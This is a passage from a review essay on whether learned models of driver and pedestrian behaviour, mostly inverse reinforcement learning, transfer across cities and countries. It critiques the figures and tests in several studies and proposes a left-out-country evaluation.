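Comparing similar roads would also help. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compares how drivers follow other cars and slow down, using ten open datasets from several countries that cover both motorways and cities. With that range, a researcher could at least avoid comparing a fast road in one country with a slow one in another.

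Even without recalibration, the German model's average speeds for the three Chinese groups were within 0.3 m/s of the recorded ones. For the fastest group, the model gave 15.4 m/s both before and after recalibration, compared with a recorded 15.1 m/s. The model receives each car's current speed as an input, which probably makes the average easy to get right, so the close match might not reflect anything common to drivers in both countries.

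The paper's main text reports only the two transfers out of Germany and leaves the other four, from China and from the United States to each of the other two countries, to an appendix. Those four required archetypes learned in China and in the United States, but the main text never compares these with the German one. The archetypes' 12 outputs are arbitrary, so comparing them directly would be pointless. A better test would be to recalibrate the German and Chinese archetypes on the same American data and check whether they predict the same driving. If they didn't, at least one of them would not be common to all drivers.

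### Repeated and inconsistent figures

Several numbers in the paper need correcting or explaining. In two worked examples, one Chinese and one American, the recalibrated model's average acceleration errors match to four decimal places, at 0.0054 forwards and 0.0117 sideways. The LSTM's forward error is 0.0532 in both examples, and its sideways errors, 0.0698 and 0.0198, differ in only one digit.

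The errors for the whole distributions repeat as well. For China, the mean squared error is $5.5\times10^{-7}$ for both forward acceleration and forward speed, which are in different units, and $5.8\times10^{-3}$ for both sideways measures. The American results have the same pattern, with $4.2\times10^{-7}$ for both forward measures and $1.7\times10^{-2}$ for both sideways ones. Copying mistakes are the most likely explanation, but a reader can't tell which numbers are right.

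Another figure appears to be impossible. The paper gives the recalibrated model's error in Chinese speeds as 0.004 m/s, but the averages for the three groups are off by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If both results describe the same drivers, the error can't be less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2+0.1^2+0.3^2}{3}}\approx 0.19\text{ m/s}.$$

In the American data, recalibration increased the error in acceleration from 0.40 to 0.46 m/s², although the paper presents these results as confirming an improvement. The paper also lists compliance with traffic regulations as an aspect of culture it investigates, but the main text contains no results on compliance.

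The definition of time to collision affects the main results. The formula divides the distance to each neighbouring car by the size of the difference in speed, whether or not the cars are getting closer. A car 40 m ahead that is pulling away at 2 m/s therefore counts as 20 seconds from a collision, the same as one closing at 2 m/s. The errors in the table show how well each model reproduces distances and relative speeds, but they are a poor measure of drivers' caution.

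### Choosing routes in five countries

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) includes a more direct transfer test, because the rewards are not trained on any data from the place where they are tested. The paper fits a separate reward to each region of the world, using 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. The features of a road include its predicted travel time, speed limit, surface and type. Worldwide, the learned rewards predicted the driver's exact route on 49.6 per cent of trips, compared with 42.8 per cent for a hand-tuned reward.

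To test transfer, Google's researchers applied the reward from each of five cities, all in different countries, in the other four. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the local reward.

| Reward learned in | Barcelona | Enschede | Nottingham | Strasbourg | Syracuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
| Enschede | −1.5 | 0 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
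| Nottingham | +0.4 | −2.8 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Strasbourg | +0.4 | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Syracuse | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 0 |

The foreign reward was less accurate in 18 of the 20 transfers, with an average loss of about 2.5 per cent over all 20. The paper attributes the losses to local preferences. That may be partly right, but the losses are very uneven. Barcelona's reward lost 9.1 per cent in Syracuse, while Syracuse's lost only 0.2 per cent in Barcelona. Different preferences alone would probably cause a noticeable loss in both directions. Perhaps Barcelona's drivers rarely face some of the choices that are common in Syracuse, so their trips provide little evidence about those choices. The data also cover only one city per country, and two Spanish cities might differ as much as Barcelona and Strasbourg do.

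The app may also have influenced the trips, since many of these people were presumably following a route it had suggested. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The most detailed version of the model, which has a separate reward for every stretch of road, corrected for this by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. That reward doesn't necessarily mean that drivers in Nottingham prefer gated roads. This version can't be moved to another city, because its rewards are tied to particular roads.

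All the regional rewards started from the same hand-tuned reward, which combines travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. That starting reward serves as an informal shared component, though training can change any part of it. The paper discusses adding parameters common to all regions but predicts little benefit, because Google has plenty of trips and accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the region. A shared component is more useful where local data are scarce, the situation DLIRL is meant for.

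### One reward in Boston and Singapore

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much of the difference between two cities' driving a model can reproduce without changing the reward, although its method, NOMAD, is not IRL. NOMAD first trains a policy to imitate drivers in one city. The policy then practises in a simulation of another city, built from that city's map, speed limits and traffic density, in which copies of the policy drive all the cars. The reward is the same everywhere: 1 for reaching the destination, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. A KL-divergence penalty keeps the policy close to what it learned from the first city's drivers.

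Without practice on the Singapore map, the Boston policy reached its destination in 42 per cent of Singapore scenarios. After practising there, the best versions reached it in 87 to 94 per cent. They also drove more like people in Singapore, raising a realism score from 0.680 to between 0.757 and 0.770. The highest achievable score was about 0.806, so the practice closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the gap. Extra practice in Boston helped much less. Wang and colleagues also added 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers to the training, which improved the results only modestly.

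Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The car left the road in 0.9 per cent of scenarios, down from 36.0 per cent, and collided in 0.7 per cent, down from 3.9 per cent. In one example of transfer in the opposite direction, a policy trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and crashed head-on. After practice on the Boston map, the cars kept right, although the reward has no term for which side to drive on. One would hope for this result if the reward represents a driver's goals and the cars learn the local convention from the environment.

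But these three numbers are not enough to describe what drivers value. A policy trained from scratch with the same reward and no human driving to imitate reached nearly every destination but drove less realistically. Much of NOMAD's human-like driving came from imitating drivers in the first city, and could include their local habits. The realism score also doesn't directly measure signalling, use of the horn or courteous gestures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map. Their results still suggest giving a model the local roads before fitting culture weights, because the weights may otherwise reflect differences in the roads.

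### A country left out of training

None of these studies learned a shared component from several countries and then tested it in a country that had contributed no data. DLIRL learned its archetype from one country and recalibrated it with data from the target country, and Google's method has no separate shared component. As of late 2026, no IRL study of driving, walking or route choice appears to have run such a test. Tran, Bui and Mai, who searched the literature up to mid-August 2026, conclude in their review that evidence for transfer across transport networks is still limited.

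Transfer between intersections has worked, though it is a much easier test than transfer between countries. Shen, Habibi and How (2018), in *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections*, used IRL to infer where pedestrians were heading and to predict their paths. Their model did better at an intersection it had not been trained on than an existing method did when trained and tested at the same intersection. They chose features with transfer in mind, and this choice may matter as much as the learning algorithm.

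Studies of pedestrians in different countries have mostly used methods other than IRL. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) examines whether models trained in one country can predict when people cross the road in the other, and groups similar cases to improve transfer. It cites an earlier comparison that used a virtual-reality simulator in both countries. A simulator suits IRL because participants in both places can face the same road and cars, though they may still expect different things from the drivers.

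Those expectations matter because it's safer to step out where drivers usually yield. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) moved a simulated pedestrian into traffic with different yielding norms and continued its training there. After this training, the pedestrian ran less often, turned back less often, and walked across more smoothly. A researcher who saw only the two styles of crossing might have inferred that they came from different pedestrians, one more anxious or hurried than the other.

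*ACME* (2026) may provide suitable data for a left-out-country test with real pedestrians. The dataset covers people and robots moving around one another at eight sites in five countries on three continents. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum, so the settings are more alike than a clear German motorway and a Chinese traffic jam. At least one country has more than one site, so researchers could check whether a reward loses more accuracy when it moves to another country than when it moves to another site in the same one.
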